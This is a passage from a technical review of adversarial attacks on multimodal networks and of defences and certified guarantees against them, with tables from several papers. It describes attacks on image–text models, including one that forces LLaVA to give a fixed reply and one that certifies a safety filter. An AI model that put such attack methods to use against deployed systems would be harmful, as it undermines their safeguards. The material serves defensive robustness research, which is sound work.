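Newer joint attacks keep the original inputs mostly intact. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, attack models that match pictures to captions. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 2/255 and replace one word per caption. Their method replaces the word that matters most to the match, then alters the picture to move its features away from those of the new caption. For this last step, it leaves out the caption word least related to the picture.

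The next table shows how often each attack broke a correct match when the model searched for the caption of a Flickr30k picture. The attacker had full access to one model, ALBEF, and tried the same altered inputs on a version of CLIP. SGA is an earlier attack that coordinates the changes.

| Attack | ALBEF (full access) | CLIP (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 57.0% | 8.3% |
| Caption only | 11.6% | 29.2% |
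| Both, without coordination | 69.5% | 29.8% |
| SGA | 97.0% | 32.4% |
| Ren and colleagues' method | 94.8% | 52.5% |

Which stream is weaker depends on what the attacker knows about the model. When the attacker had full access to it, altering the picture did five times as much damage as replacing a word. In the transfer test, where the attack was built on a different model, replacing a word did more than three times as much damage as altering the picture. Coordinating the changes to both streams can greatly strengthen an attack, although some of SGA's advantage comes from using several versions of each picture.

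The attack limits how many words it replaces but doesn't require the caption to keep its meaning, so the model may be right to stop matching some altered captions to their images. For example, if "dog" becomes "cat", the caption should no longer match a picture of a dog.

Joint attacks also worked on a model that writes answers. Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, tried to make LLaVA reply "I am sorry" whatever it was asked. Its replies scored higher the closer they were to that phrase, with 0.42 for no attack, 0.69 when only the picture was altered and 0.68 when only the text was altered. Altering both without coordination gave 0.79, and optimising them together gave 0.87. The text changes were small shifts in the model's internal representation of the words, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could do the same by typing.

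The most effective changes to each stream can also conflict. *Band Together* (2026) analyses attacks that promote an item to many users at once by altering the features of its picture and description. The gradients for the two streams come mainly from different groups of users, so the changes can work against each other and limit the benefit of attacking both streams.

### Adding a second bad stream

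A defence for one stream may give little protection once the attacker can reach another. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* by attacking both the images and the labels given to CLIP encoders trained with TeCoA, which prepares them for altered images. The attacker could change each pixel value by 1/255 and replace one word or word fragment in a label such as "This is a photo of a dog".

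Their own method, MMCoA, trains both encoders. One part of the loss matches altered images to clean labels, and the other matches clean images to altered labels. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent:

| Training | Clean | Image attacked | Labels attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.2 | 0.8 | 13.7 | 1.8 |
| TeCoA (altered images) | 63.3 | 41.5 | 15.8 | 12.0 |
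| Altered labels only | 51.5 | 3.1 | 50.8 | 8.0 |
| MMCoA (both) | 67.8 | 46.6 | 41.3 | 30.0 |

TeCoA lost most of its benefit when the attacker altered the labels as well as the images. Training only on altered labels left the network weak against altered images. MMCoA did much better when both were altered, though it was less robust to altered labels than the network trained only on them. The number of classes also matters. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten, altering the labels as well lowered TeCoA's accuracy only from 85.1 to 79.5 per cent.

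Joint training helped CLIP more than it helped camera–lidar detectors, possibly because CLIP's encoders work separately until the final comparison, so each can learn to resist attacks on its own input. But the advantage almost disappeared on new data. After training on ImageNet, MMCoA averaged 21.9 per cent accuracy under the combined attack on 14 other data sets, compared with 20.5 per cent for TeCoA.

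Worst-case accuracy is probably lower than reported for every network. Without a defence, accuracy was higher with both streams attacked than with only the image attacked, so the search missed stronger attacks. Zhou and colleagues combined a standard image attack with a standard text attack, and a coordinated search might reduce accuracy further. Attacking both streams may be unrealistic, because the operator of an image classifier normally writes the labels.

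Ren and colleagues' transferred attack is further evidence against relying on a robust image encoder. It broke 64.6 per cent of correct matches for a TeCoA model and 52.2 per cent for a FARE model, compared with 52.5 per cent for ordinary CLIP. They don't report picture-only and caption-only attacks on the robust models, but the replaced word in the caption is a likely cause of the broken matches, since TeCoA and FARE make only the image encoder robust. No comparable test exists for the odd-one-out network, which Yang and colleagues attacked through one stream at a time.

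### What a test has to report

Readers need five pieces of information to interpret a claim of multimodal robustness:

- **Streams attacked.** The report should say which streams the attacker altered, and whether the search coordinated the changes or computed them separately.
- **Limit per stream.** Each limit needs its own unit, along with the exchange rate if the attacker has a total to divide. Fang and colleagues give their image limit as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another, which makes their scores hard to compare with anyone else's.
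- **Attacker knowledge.** This includes access to each encoder, the fusion step and any defence. It also includes where the attacker can make changes, since altering features requires access that an ordinary user doesn't have.
- **Number of steps.** The size of the steps matters too. Zhou and colleagues used 100 steps of PGD, but each step was as large as the whole limit, so the search could not make fine adjustments.
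- **Both baselines.** The MFNet study concludes that fusion was as vulnerable as a single-stream model, but it gives no single-stream scores to support this.

When the attacker can reach every stream, leaving out the camera no longer guarantees a clean input, because the attacker can alter the lidar instead. The leave-out baseline then becomes the best single-stream model under attack, which is also the same-attack baseline. If the attacker has a total amount of perturbation to divide between streams, the attack on that model should use the whole amount, because the model has only one stream.

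## Guarantees that hold when some inputs are corrupted

A certificate covers every change within its limit, including changes that even a well-documented attack test might miss. For example, the odd-one-out network by Yang and colleagues did well under adaptive attacks but has no certificate, so a better search might still defeat it.

Certificates for multimodal networks come in two kinds. A stream-count certificate holds even if an attacker changes r of the streams in any way, as long as the others stay intact. A limited-change certificate holds even if the attacker alters every stream, as long as the changes stay within a limit, such as eight video frames and eight sound samples. Neither kind implies the other, since a limited-change certificate may cover a faint change to camera and lidar together, which a certificate for one corrupted stream does not, but may not cover a camera that has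 gone black, which the one-stream certificate does.

### Counting votes

The simplest stream-count certificate comes from a vote. The designer trains a separate classifier on each stream, and the answer with the most votes wins. A corrupted stream can at worst take one vote from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The answer therefore survives r corrupted streams if

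lead > 2r

With five streams and a vote of 4–1, the lead is three. One corrupted stream can reduce the vote to 3–2 without changing the answer, but two can reverse the answer by making the vote 2–3.

A car on the road has access only to the votes after any attack, but the same arithmetic can be used to infer the clean result. If the observed vote is 4–1 and at most one stream is corrupt, the clean vote was at least 3–2 for the same answer.

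Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, divide the input features into non-overlapping sets, train one classifier on each set, and take a plurality vote. The prediction is guaranteed not to change if the number of corrupted features is at most half the winning class's vote lead over the runner-up, rounded down, with an adjustment for ties. They show that a plurality vote can't give a better guarantee if the attacker can set a corrupted classifier's vote at will.

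Their guarantee also covers tampering with the training data. Their example is a sensor network in which an attacker controls one sensor and can alter its readings in every training example. Only one classifier ever uses that sensor, so the attacker still controls only one vote.

Votes for answers outside the top two normally contribute nothing to the guarantee, but a run-off can use them. Suppose four classifiers vote 2–1–1 for A, B and C, and ties go to A. Moving one vote from A to B makes B the winner. In a run-off between A and B, each classifier picks whichever of the two it scores higher. If the classifiers that voted for B and C both rank A second, A still wins when any one classifier is corrupted.

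Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on small images and tabular data. The median guarantee covered 13 corrupted pixels on CIFAR-10, compared with 10 for the best earlier method, and four corrupted features on a weather dataset, compared with one. But a designer can divide an image's pixels among many voting classifiers, while a car with three sensors allows only three votes, one per sensor.

### What the vote costs

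The next table shows the tradeoff in an invented case with two answers, where each stream's classifier is right 80 per cent of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. The last two columns give the share of examples on which the vote is both right and certain to stay right.

| Streams | Right on clean data | Certified, one corrupted | Certified, two corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 51.2% | 0% |
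| 5 | 94.2% | 73.7% | 32.8% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 85.2% | 57.7% |

With three streams, only a unanimous vote has a large enough lead, so the certified accuracy can't exceed the accuracy of the weakest stream. These figures also assume that the attacker can pick a different stream for each example. If the attacker always corrupts the same stream, the vote is right whenever the other two classifiers are both right, which is 64 per cent of the time.

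The larger drawback is that the classifiers can't combine complementary information. On the kitchen videos, no single stream is right more than 19 per cent of the time, so a three-stream vote couldn't certify more than 19 per cent of the clips. Voting fails on a meme whose words and picture are harmless separately but hateful together, because each classifier correctly labels its own stream harmless.

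Correlated mistakes lower the accuracy further. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) notes that majority voting across modalities assumes independent streams or uncorrelated errors. The certificate doesn't need this assumption, because a 4–1 vote keeps the same majority if one vote changes, whatever caused the original mistake. But it does require a correct count of the votes that can fail together. If two of three votes come from the same camera, one bad camera can change both, so the vote no longer guarantees the result.

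Voting between two streams can't guarantee a correct result if one is corrupted, because changing one vote can erase the maximum lead of two. A fixed rule for ties can protect one of the possible outcomes. For example, if a car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, and both would correctly report one, the car will still brake if one sensor is corrupted. But under this rule, one faulty sensor can also stop the car on an empty road.

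### Voting over small samples of each stream

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, give a limited-change certificate that keeps fusion inside each vote. Their method works with any number of streams and treats each one as a collection of elements, such as pixels, video frames or sound samples. For a video clip with sound, it works as follows:

1. Draw k₁ video frames and k₂ sound samples at random, and blank out the rest.
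2. Run the fusion network on what remains and record its answer.
3. Repeat this many times and choose the most common answer, A.
4. From the vote counts, calculate a cautious lower estimate of A's true share of the votes, p_A, and a cautious upper estimate of the runner-up's, p_B.
5. Check whether the gap is large enough for the certificate.

Suppose the attacker alters r₁ of the n₁ video frames and r₂ of the n₂ sound samples. The chance that a random draw contains no altered element is

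u = [C(n₁ − r₁, k₁) / C(n₁, k₁)] × [C(n₂ − r₂, k₂) / C(n₂, k₂)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. In the worst case, every draw that the attacker can touch originally voted for A and now votes for the runner-up. The lead then falls by twice the share of touched draws, so apart from a tiny rounding correction, the certificate holds if

p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − u)

The same rule applies to a vote between five whole streams, with each stream treated as one element and drawn one at a time. With one corrupted stream, u is 0.8 and the required lead is 0.4, which a 4–1 vote meets with its lead of 0.6. With two corrupted streams, the required lead rises to 0.8, and a 4–1 vote no longer meets it.

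### Emotions and roads

Wang and colleagues tested the method on RAVDESS, a set of recordings in which actors speak with different emotions. Each 3.6-second clip has 108 video frames and 79,380 sound samples. The network had to recognise one of seven emotions from five of the frames and 1,000 of the sound samples. They trained the network on inputs with most elements removed, because a network trained only on complete clips does badly when given so few frames and sound samples.

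The MMCert paper compares its method with randomised ablation, an earlier certificate for single-stream models that draws all its elements from one pool. For two streams, randomised ablation drew 3,000 elements from a combined pool of frames and sound samples, a number that gave accuracy similar to MMCert's without an attack. When the attacker could alter eight elements in each stream, MMCert guaranteed correct answers for more than 40 per cent of test clips and randomised ablation for none. When the attacker could alter ten in each stream, MMCert could not guarantee a correct answer for any clip either.

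The zeros partly reflect the number of votes. Wang and colleagues used 100 draws for each clip and allowed a 0.1 per cent chance of error. Even if all 100 draws agree, the most they can conclude at that confidence is that p_A is at least about 0.915. Putting their settings into the formula gives these requirements:

| Method and attack | Chance that a draw is untouched | Lead required |
|---|---|---|
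| MMCert, 8 elements per stream | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| MMCert, 10 elements per stream | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Randomised ablation, 8 elements per stream | 0.54 | 0.92 |

In the last two rows, no clip could pass even with a unanimous vote. More draws would let some clips pass, though each draw requires another run of the network. MMCert still has an advantage, because it can take a different fraction of each stream and needs a smaller lead for the same attack. But the contrast between 40 per cent and zero overstates that advantage.

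The guarantee also depends on what the attacker can do to the elements. With a limit of ten elements per stream, certified accuracy was above 40 per cent if the attacker could only insert elements and above 60 per cent if they could only delete them. Altering an element does more damage because it both removes genuine evidence and adds false evidence.

The other task was to mark the drivable road in street scenes from KITTI, using a colour image and a depth image. MMCert again did better than randomised ablation at every combination of limits tested. The guarantee also improved when MMCert drew fewer pixels from the stream that the attacker could alter more, because fewer draws then contained an altered pixel.

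### When most of one stream is altered

As the altered share of the video approaches 100 per cent, the chance of drawing only clean frames falls to zero. Because u is a product that includes this chance, it also falls to zero, even if the sound is clean. The lead can't exceed 1, so the certificate needs u to be at least 0.5 and fails long before that point. With five frames in each draw, this allows at most 13 altered frames out of 108, even if the sound is intact and the number of draws is unlimited. With the video intact, the limit is 54 altered sound samples out of 79,380.

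MMCert therefore does not protect against an attacker who controls a whole camera or microphone. The only exception is k₁ = 0, which draws no video frames. The video part of u is then 1 however the video is corrupted, but the network has become the leave-out model.

The certificate also doesn't cover most of the attacks in earlier experiments. PGD usually changes almost every value in a stream by a small amount, whereas MMCert's guarantee covers a limited number of elements, each changed by any amount. Eight sound samples last about a third of a millisecond. In the road experiment, the formula allows at most 31 altered pixels out of 465,750 in each image, however many draws the network makes. A six-by-six-pixel patch would exceed that limit.

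### A limit on the size of the change

For attacks that change every value slightly, a more suitable guarantee limits the overall size of the change. Yang and colleagues derived one in their 2024 paper on modality preference (a separate group from the designers of the odd-one-out network). Their bound for an attack on one stream has a companion for attacks on both:

radius ≥ (c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / √((c₁τ₁)² + (c₂τ₂)²)

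The radius is the size of the smallest change that makes the network score the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer equally. The margin ζ measures how clearly a stream's features favour the right answer. As in the single-stream bound, c is the stream's weight and τ is its sensitivity to changes in the input. The constant β doesn't depend on the input.

The numerator of the fraction is the correct answer's lead. Changes of size d₁ in one stream and d₂ in the other can reduce that lead by at most c₁τ₁d₁ + c₂τ₂d₂. When an attacker splits a budget between the streams, the total size of the attack is √(d₁² + d₂²), and the largest possible reduction for a given total is that total times the denominator. To erase the lead, the attacker therefore needs a total at least as large as the fraction.

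Suppose both streams have a margin of 2, β is zero, and the sensitivities are τ₁ = 1 and τ₂ = 3. With equal weights of 1, the guaranteed radius is 4/√10, or about 1.26. Reducing the weight on the sensitive stream to 0.3 lowers the lead to 2.6 but raises the radius to 1.93. The table also gives the guarantees against attacks on a single stream:

| Weight c₂ | Lead | Both attacked | Only stream 1 attacked | Only stream 2 attacked |
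|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.26 | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.3 | 2.60 | 1.93 | 2.60 | 2.89 |
| 0.11 | 2.22 | 2.11 | 2.22 | 6.67 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | No limit |

With equal weights, attacking both streams is hardly more effective than attacking the sensitive one alone. The best weight for the joint guarantee is 1/9, but at that weight fusion is only 5 per cent better than using stream 1 alone.

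A low weight on stream 2 can also cause errors when stream 2 is the more informative one. If stream 1 has a margin of −0.5, which points to a wrong answer, and stream 2 has a margin of 2, equal weights give the correct answer a lead of 1.5. Lowering stream 2's weight to 0.3 reduces the lead to 0.1, and lowering it to 1/9 gives the wrong answer.

### Training for a larger guaranteed radius

CRMT, the training method based on this bound, increases the weaker stream's margin and then adjusts the fusion weights. In an ordinary final layer, the same parameters determine both the margins and the weights, so improving one can worsen the other. Yang and colleagues therefore give each stream a classifier whose vectors for the different answers have length one and are at right angles to each other, and they use a separate set of weights to control how much each stream counts.

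The margin penalty automatically concentrates on the weaker stream. With two possible answers and stream margins of 3 and 0.5, the penalty is log(e⁻³ + e⁻⁰·⁵), and the weaker stream contributes more than 90 per cent of the sum inside the logarithm. Adjusting the fusion weights without first enlarging the margins helped only slightly, and the orthogonal classifiers alone didn't improve robustness.

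The next table gives percentage accuracy when PGD perturbs both streams and the perturbations have a total size of 0.5. Kinetics-Sounds and VGGSound combine pictures with sound, and UCF101 combines video frames with optical flow.

| Training | Kinetics-Sounds | UCF101 | VGGSound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.8 | 43.1 | 5.6 |
| CRMT | 46.8 | 43.3 | 12.4 |
| Adversarial training | 50.7 | 59.8 | 40.9 |
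| CRMT with adversarial training | 60.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 |

CRMT made a large difference on Kinetics-Sounds, but on the other two data sets nearly all the robustness came from adversarial training. CRMT also improved clean accuracy on all three, so some of its gain under attack probably comes from its being a better classifier overall.

Results were weaker when the streams interacted before the final layer. With a fusion method that exchanges information between the encoders, CRMT raised accuracy under PGD only from 32.1 to 33.6 per cent. Yang and colleagues extended the bound to this case by measuring how sensitive each stream's margin is to changes in the other stream. They applied only the margin step to a transformer, because each of its tokens depends on both inputs, which violates the original bound's assumption.

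### Are the guaranteed sizes large enough?

The scores in the table are accuracies under particular attacks, not certified accuracies. Certifying an example requires a value of τ that is certain to be large enough, and Yang and colleagues say that determining this constant for the original margins takes a lot of computation. A value estimated from sample inputs could be too small, which would invalidate the proof.

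The attacks set an upper limit on the share of examples that any method could certify. On Kinetics-Sounds, the most robust network had 60.2 per cent accuracy under PGD, so at most that share of examples can have a valid radius of more than 0.5. For CRMT without adversarial training, the limit on VGGSound is 12.4 per cent.

Even a radius of 1.0, the size that Yang and colleagues used for attacks on one stream, would be small compared with the attacks in other experiments. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, it allows every value to change by about 0.0026, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps. Changing every value by 2/255, a common limit in tests of image–text models, gives an overall size of about 3, and changing every value by 8/255 gives about 12. A certificate of radius 1.0 therefore wouldn't cover these attacks.

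### Learning which answers to rule out

In *Multimodal Negative Learning*, Gong and colleagues adapted the bound to late fusion. If the attack leaves the fusion weights unchanged, the formula stays the same, except that the weights sum to 1, each margin is the lead in a stream's own output, and β is removed.

Their training method tries to enlarge the weaker stream's margin without making it imitate the stronger stream. For each example, the stronger stream is the one that gives the right answer a higher probability and also has a larger margin. It then guides the weaker stream, but only on the wrong answers:

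guidance loss = −Σ over wrong answers of (strong stream's probability) × log(weak stream's probability)

Training the weak stream to copy the strong stream on every answer could erase evidence that only the weak stream carries. Gong and colleagues found that some videos the weak stream had classified correctly were misclassified under this guidance. On a set of posts labelled by sentiment, accuracy was 79.5 per cent with guidance on only the wrong answers and 78.9 per cent with guidance on all answers.

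Under the bound, larger margins give a larger guaranteed radius, but this doesn't prove that the training produces larger margins. On its own, the guidance loss can shrink them, because it rewards the weak stream for giving probability to the wrong answers that get the most probability from the strong stream. The ordinary classification losses have to counteract this. The weak stream's margin did grow in measurements on the sentiment posts and on CREMA-D, a set of emotional speech videos.

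On CREMA-D, the method raised the accuracy of plain late fusion from 68.0 to 73.7 per cent on clean data and from 52.4 to 57.3 per cent under heavy noise. Gains were usually smaller when the fusion weights depended on confidence. Gong and colleagues suggest that such weights reduce the influence of the weaker stream while training is improving that stream. All these tests used random noise or blanked text, so they don't measure resistance to a worst-case attack or the size of the guaranteed radii.

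### Certifying words and pictures together

A bound on the overall size of a change doesn't suit written text, where an attacker replaces whole words. Certifying the text and the image separately doesn't guarantee the right answer when both are changed. Suppose the right answer has a lead of 3, and the worst allowed change to either stream reduces it by 2. Either change alone leaves a lead of 1, but if the reductions add, both together bring it to −1 and the model answers wrongly.

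Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, therefore certify both streams in one calculation. They apply it to a safety filter for posts that combine text and an image:

1. Make many copies of the post, randomly changing the text and adding random noise to the image.
2. Record the share of copies that the filter classifies as unsafe.
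3. Calculate how far this share could fall if an attacker changed up to d words or word fragments and altered the image by up to a size of ε.
4. Certify the "unsafe" verdict if the share would stay above a threshold.

The calculation ranks the possible copies by how much rarer the attack would make them, then assumes that the "unsafe" verdicts all fall on the copies that become rarest. For an attack on the image alone, it gives a simple formula:

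guaranteed size = σ × (Φ⁻¹(share) − Φ⁻¹(threshold))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5 and the filter classifies 90 per cent of copies as unsafe, a threshold of 50 per cent gives a guaranteed size of 0.64. A threshold of 10 per cent doubles the guaranteed size to 1.28, but the filter would then block more harmless posts, because it would block any post it classifies as unsafe in more than 10 per cent of noisy copies.

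A version of MMCert's subsampling certified none of a set of hateful memes whose text and image are each harmless alone, whatever fraction of each stream it kept. Removing most of the words or pixels presumably destroys the combination that makes the meme hateful. MMCert could certify emotions from small samples because a few frames of a face and fragments of a voice are often enough to identify the emotion.

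Delattre and colleagues cite COMMIT for sensor fusion, which certifies systems with several sensors against geometric transformations. Certificates for large multimodal models mostly cover individual parts, such as the image encoder. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that certifying the whole process, from fusion to the generated text, remains difficult.

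## Shared information between streams as a limit on robustness

No training method can restore information that the intact streams don't carry. If only the camera can show that a traffic light is red, a car whose camera fails can't recover the colour from its lidar. Information theory provides a way to calculate how much of the answer can still be determined from the remaining streams when one is lost.

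### Four kinds of information

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures in bits how much an input X reveals about an answer Y. One bit settles a fair coin toss. In 2010, Williams and Beer introduced partial information decomposition, which splits the information that several streams carry about the answer. For two streams, *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) writes it as

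I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is the redundant information, which both streams carry. U₁ is unique to stream 1, and U₂ is unique to stream 2. S is the synergy, the information available only when both streams are used together. Losing stream 1 therefore removes U₁ + S and leaves R + U₂.

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates synergy with an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. Neither letter reveals the message alone. Two copies of the unencrypted letter would be purely redundant. The table gives small examples in bits. In the last two rows, each stream is an independent coin toss with outcome 0 or 1.

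| Example | R | U₁ | U₂ | S | Left without stream 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both streams show the answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only stream 1 shows it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only stream 2 shows it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer is "yes" if the tosses differ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer is "yes" if both tosses are 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

The values in the last two rows come from *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). The last row also shows that bits don't translate directly into accuracy. Stream 2 still provides 0.31 bits, but the best guess without stream 1 is right 75 per cent of the time, the same as always answering "no".

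Researchers disagree about how to measure the four parts, and Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches. In a standard test case, the streams are two independent coin tosses and the answer is the pair of results. Williams and Beer's own measure gives one bit of redundancy here, although the tosses share no information. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) describes the opposite intuition, that independent streams provide completely different information and should have no redundancy. A better formula may not resolve the dispute, because *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that some of the properties researchers want can't all hold at once.

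The dispute doesn't affect how much information about the answer survives when a stream is lost. In the coin-toss case, Williams and Beer's measure gives R = 1 and U₂ = 0, while the opposite view gives R = 0 and U₂ = 1. Either way, one bit remains if stream 1 is lost, because R + U₂ always equals the ordinary mutual information between stream 2 and the answer.

A positive R doesn't guarantee that comparing the streams can reveal a bad one. In the last row of the table, R is 0.31 even though the tosses are independent. Every combination of tosses occurs in normal data, so changing one never creates a visible mismatch.

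Liang and colleagues also estimated the four parts for real data sets. On AV-MNIST, which pairs pictures and recordings of digits, their figures imply that about 91 per cent of the information survives without the sound but only 11 per cent without the picture. On VQA 2.0, 75 per cent of the information is synergy, so at most a quarter can survive the loss of either the image or the question. These shares are rough. On artificial data where all the information was synergistic, their two estimators gave synergy shares of only about half to two thirds.

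The results of a test with missing streams fit the formula. The drop in performance when a stream was missing correlated at 0.8 with the unique information the model took from that stream. Where there was almost no unique information, the drop correlated at 0.73 with synergy and 0.01 with redundancy.

### A ceiling for total control

An attacker with total control of the camera can replace every image with a blank one. The network's output then depends only on the lidar, which makes the network a lidar-only model. The attacker's best option does at least as much damage as the blank image, so

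worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy with a blank camera ≤ accuracy of the best lidar-only model

This ceiling holds for any architecture and any training method, even if a warning tells the network that the camera is under attack.

"Best" here means the best possible model, which a particular trained leave-out model may not be. For attacks on the video in CMU-MOSI, a dataset of filmed opinions about movies, Yang and colleagues used a model with text and sound as the leave-out baseline. It scored 73.36 per cent, lower than the 75.23 per cent for text alone.

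The ceiling doesn't apply to attackers who can make only small changes, because the altered stream still carries information. Suppose a camera reading is 0.2 when the answer is "no" and 0.8 when it is "yes". An attacker who can shift the reading by at most 0.1 can't push it past 0.5, so a network that checks whether the reading is above 0.5 will always be right, even if the lidar carries no information about the answer and the leave-out model can only guess. With a limit of 0.3, the attacker can move both readings to 0.5, which is as damaging as blanking the camera.

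Some of the results from Yang and colleagues are above the leave-out baseline. The table gives the percentage of kitchen videos in which the odd-one-out network named both the verb and the noun correctly:

| Test | Frames attacked | Flow attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-out model | 21.9 | 23.8 | 25.6 |
| Transfer attack | 24.5 | 25.6 | 27.1 |
| Attack towards a random action | 17.5 | 24.5 | 27.7 |
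| Main adaptive attack | 16.8 | 22.1 | 22.1 |

Under the transfer attack, the defended network beat the leave-out model by 1.5 to 2.6 points. The altered stream probably still helped, but extra training may explain part of the lead, since the defended network also beat the undefended one by 1.2 points on clean data. Yang and colleagues call the leave-out score an upper bound, but elsewhere they limit this claim to networks without adversarially trained encoders, which could extract more from the altered stream.

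### Why two streams can't settle a conflict

The leave-out ceiling assumes that the network could know which stream is bad. Without that knowledge, the limit for two streams is much lower.

Suppose the camera image shows a car and the lidar data fits an empty road. An attacker may have hidden a real car from the lidar or added a fake one to the image. The network receives the same input in both cases and gives the same answer, so it must be wrong in one of them.

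The same reasoning limits accuracy over a whole data set. Suppose scenes A and B have different correct answers, and a network gets both right whatever an attacker does to either stream. An attacker can pair A's camera image with B's lidar data by changing the lidar data in scene A, so the network must give A's answer for this input. An attacker can also produce the same input by changing the camera image in scene B, so the network must give B's answer. It can't give both, so all the scenes a network gets right under every such attack must have the same answer.

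Worst-case accuracy therefore can't exceed what a network would achieve by ignoring both streams and always giving the most common answer. If "car" and "no car" are equally common, the limit is 50 per cent, even if the camera and the lidar are each perfectly accurate on their own.

The argument assumes that the attacker can choose either stream for each scene and change it completely. If nine out of ten attacks target the camera, a network that sides with the lidar will be right in 90 per cent of the conflicts they cause, provided that the lidar alone is accurate. A norm limit can also help, because a small change to a picture of an empty road may not make it match a real picture of a car. If neither applies, the system can still respond to the conflict by stopping the car or asking a person.

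### What a third stream adds

As in the odd-one-out defence, a third stream can settle a conflict when the two intact streams agree, but not if the third stream can't distinguish between the answers in dispute. Suppose the camera indicates a car, the lidar indicates a van, and a microphone records an engine that could belong to either. The conflict remains. To guarantee the right answer when any one of three streams may be bad, each stream must be able to identify that answer by itself. Worst-case accuracy therefore can't exceed the accuracy of the best possible model for the weakest single stream. Voting certificates have the same limit, but this argument applies to every possible network.

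More generally, suppose that an attacker fully controls r of k streams:

- If the network knows which streams are bad, any k − r streams must be enough to identify the answer.
- If it doesn't, any k − 2r streams must be enough.

If one of five streams may be corrupted, any three must be enough to determine the correct output, so the network can still use information that no single stream carries. But these counts only apply if the streams can fail separately. The video frames and optical flow in EPIC-Kitchens can't, because the flow is computed from the frames.

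### Kitchens and roads

Yang and colleagues trained models on every combination of streams in their three tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for cars and pedestrians on KITTI, where it gives average precision:

| Streams available | EPIC-Kitchens actions | CMU-MOSI | KITTI cars | KITTI pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 30.2 | 79.8 | 93.5 | 81.5 |
| Best pair | 25.6 | 78.6 | 93.2 | 80.5 |
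| Worst pair | 21.9 | 69.8 | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| Best single stream | 19.0 | 75.2 | 92.9 | 76.3 |
| Worst single stream | 12.1 | 59.3 | 87.0 | 71.7 |

The kitchen streams are the most complementary, because the frames are especially useful for nouns and the optical flow for verbs. Removing the frames lowers noun accuracy from 42.1 to 31.4 per cent but verb accuracy only from 59.0 to 55.8 per cent. Removing the flow lowers verb accuracy to 50.0 per cent and noun accuracy to 37.2 per cent.

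These scores give rough estimates of the best possible performance when an attacker fully controls one stream. On EPIC-Kitchens, a network that knew the frames were bad could reach about 21.9 per cent. If the attacker could secretly choose a different stream for each clip, the limit would be about 12.1 per cent, the score for sound alone, though a better sound model would raise it. For cars on KITTI, the corresponding scores are 90.4 and 87.0, so even the weakest stream is nearly enough on its own.

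A complementary stream improves clean accuracy more, but the improvement disappears when that stream fails. Adding stream 1 to stream 2 provides U₁ + S, which is exactly what the network loses if an attacker blanks stream 1. On EPIC-Kitchens, the frames raise action accuracy by 8.3 points, from 21.9 to 30.2, and losing them lowers it by the same amount. On KITTI, adding the camera to the two depth maps raises the score for cars by only 3.1 points, so the score falls less if the camera is lost.

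An engineer who chooses sensors by clean accuracy alone may therefore leave out the ones that would help most when a sensor fails. Kim and Ghosh similarly note that feature selection usually removes redundant inputs, even though these protect a fusion model when a source is corrupted. Overlap between streams also makes a bad one easier to detect, as in the odd-one-out tests on KITTI.

This isn't a reason to avoid complementary streams, because a network that loses stream 1 still has, in principle, R + U₂, the same information as a network that never had stream 1. In practice, it is hard to get the first network to use that information as well as the second does.

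### Do more streams help when one is missing?

The October 2026 study *Do More Modalities Always Help?* measured how much worse image–text networks perform when the image is missing. It covered nine network designs on three tasks: detecting hateful memes, classifying chest X-rays with text, and deciding whether a sentence follows from a picture (SNLI-VE). For each of the 27 combinations, it compared a network trained and tested with both streams, the same network tested without images, and a text-only network.

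Networks with both streams scored highest in 26 combinations and tied with text-only in the other. With the images removed, they scored below the text-only network in all 27. These are some of the F1 scores on SNLI-VE (F1 combines precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100):

| Network | Both streams | Text-only network | Image removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion by cross-attention | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 |
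| Fusion by concatenation | 86.22 | 81.84 | 73.04 |
| CLIP, averaged features | 76.62 | 76.52 | 74.15 |
| BLIP-2 | 81.72 | 77.51 | 70.64 |

The middle column divides the loss into two parts. For cross-attention, the drop from 86.64 to 81.85 reflects information that the text-only network couldn't supply. The further drop to 66.35 was avoidable, because the text-only network did better with the same words. Averaged over all 27 combinations, the total loss was 4.7 points, of which 3.3 were avoidable by this measure, so most of the damage came from how the networks had learned to use the streams.

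The size of the unavoidable part depends on the data set as well as the task. The researchers acknowledge concerns that the wording of SNLI-VE sentences can give away the answer, which would make the text more informative than it should be. The meme results are less informative because many scores are between 66 and 69, and a model that labels every meme hateful would score 66.7 if half the memes are hateful.

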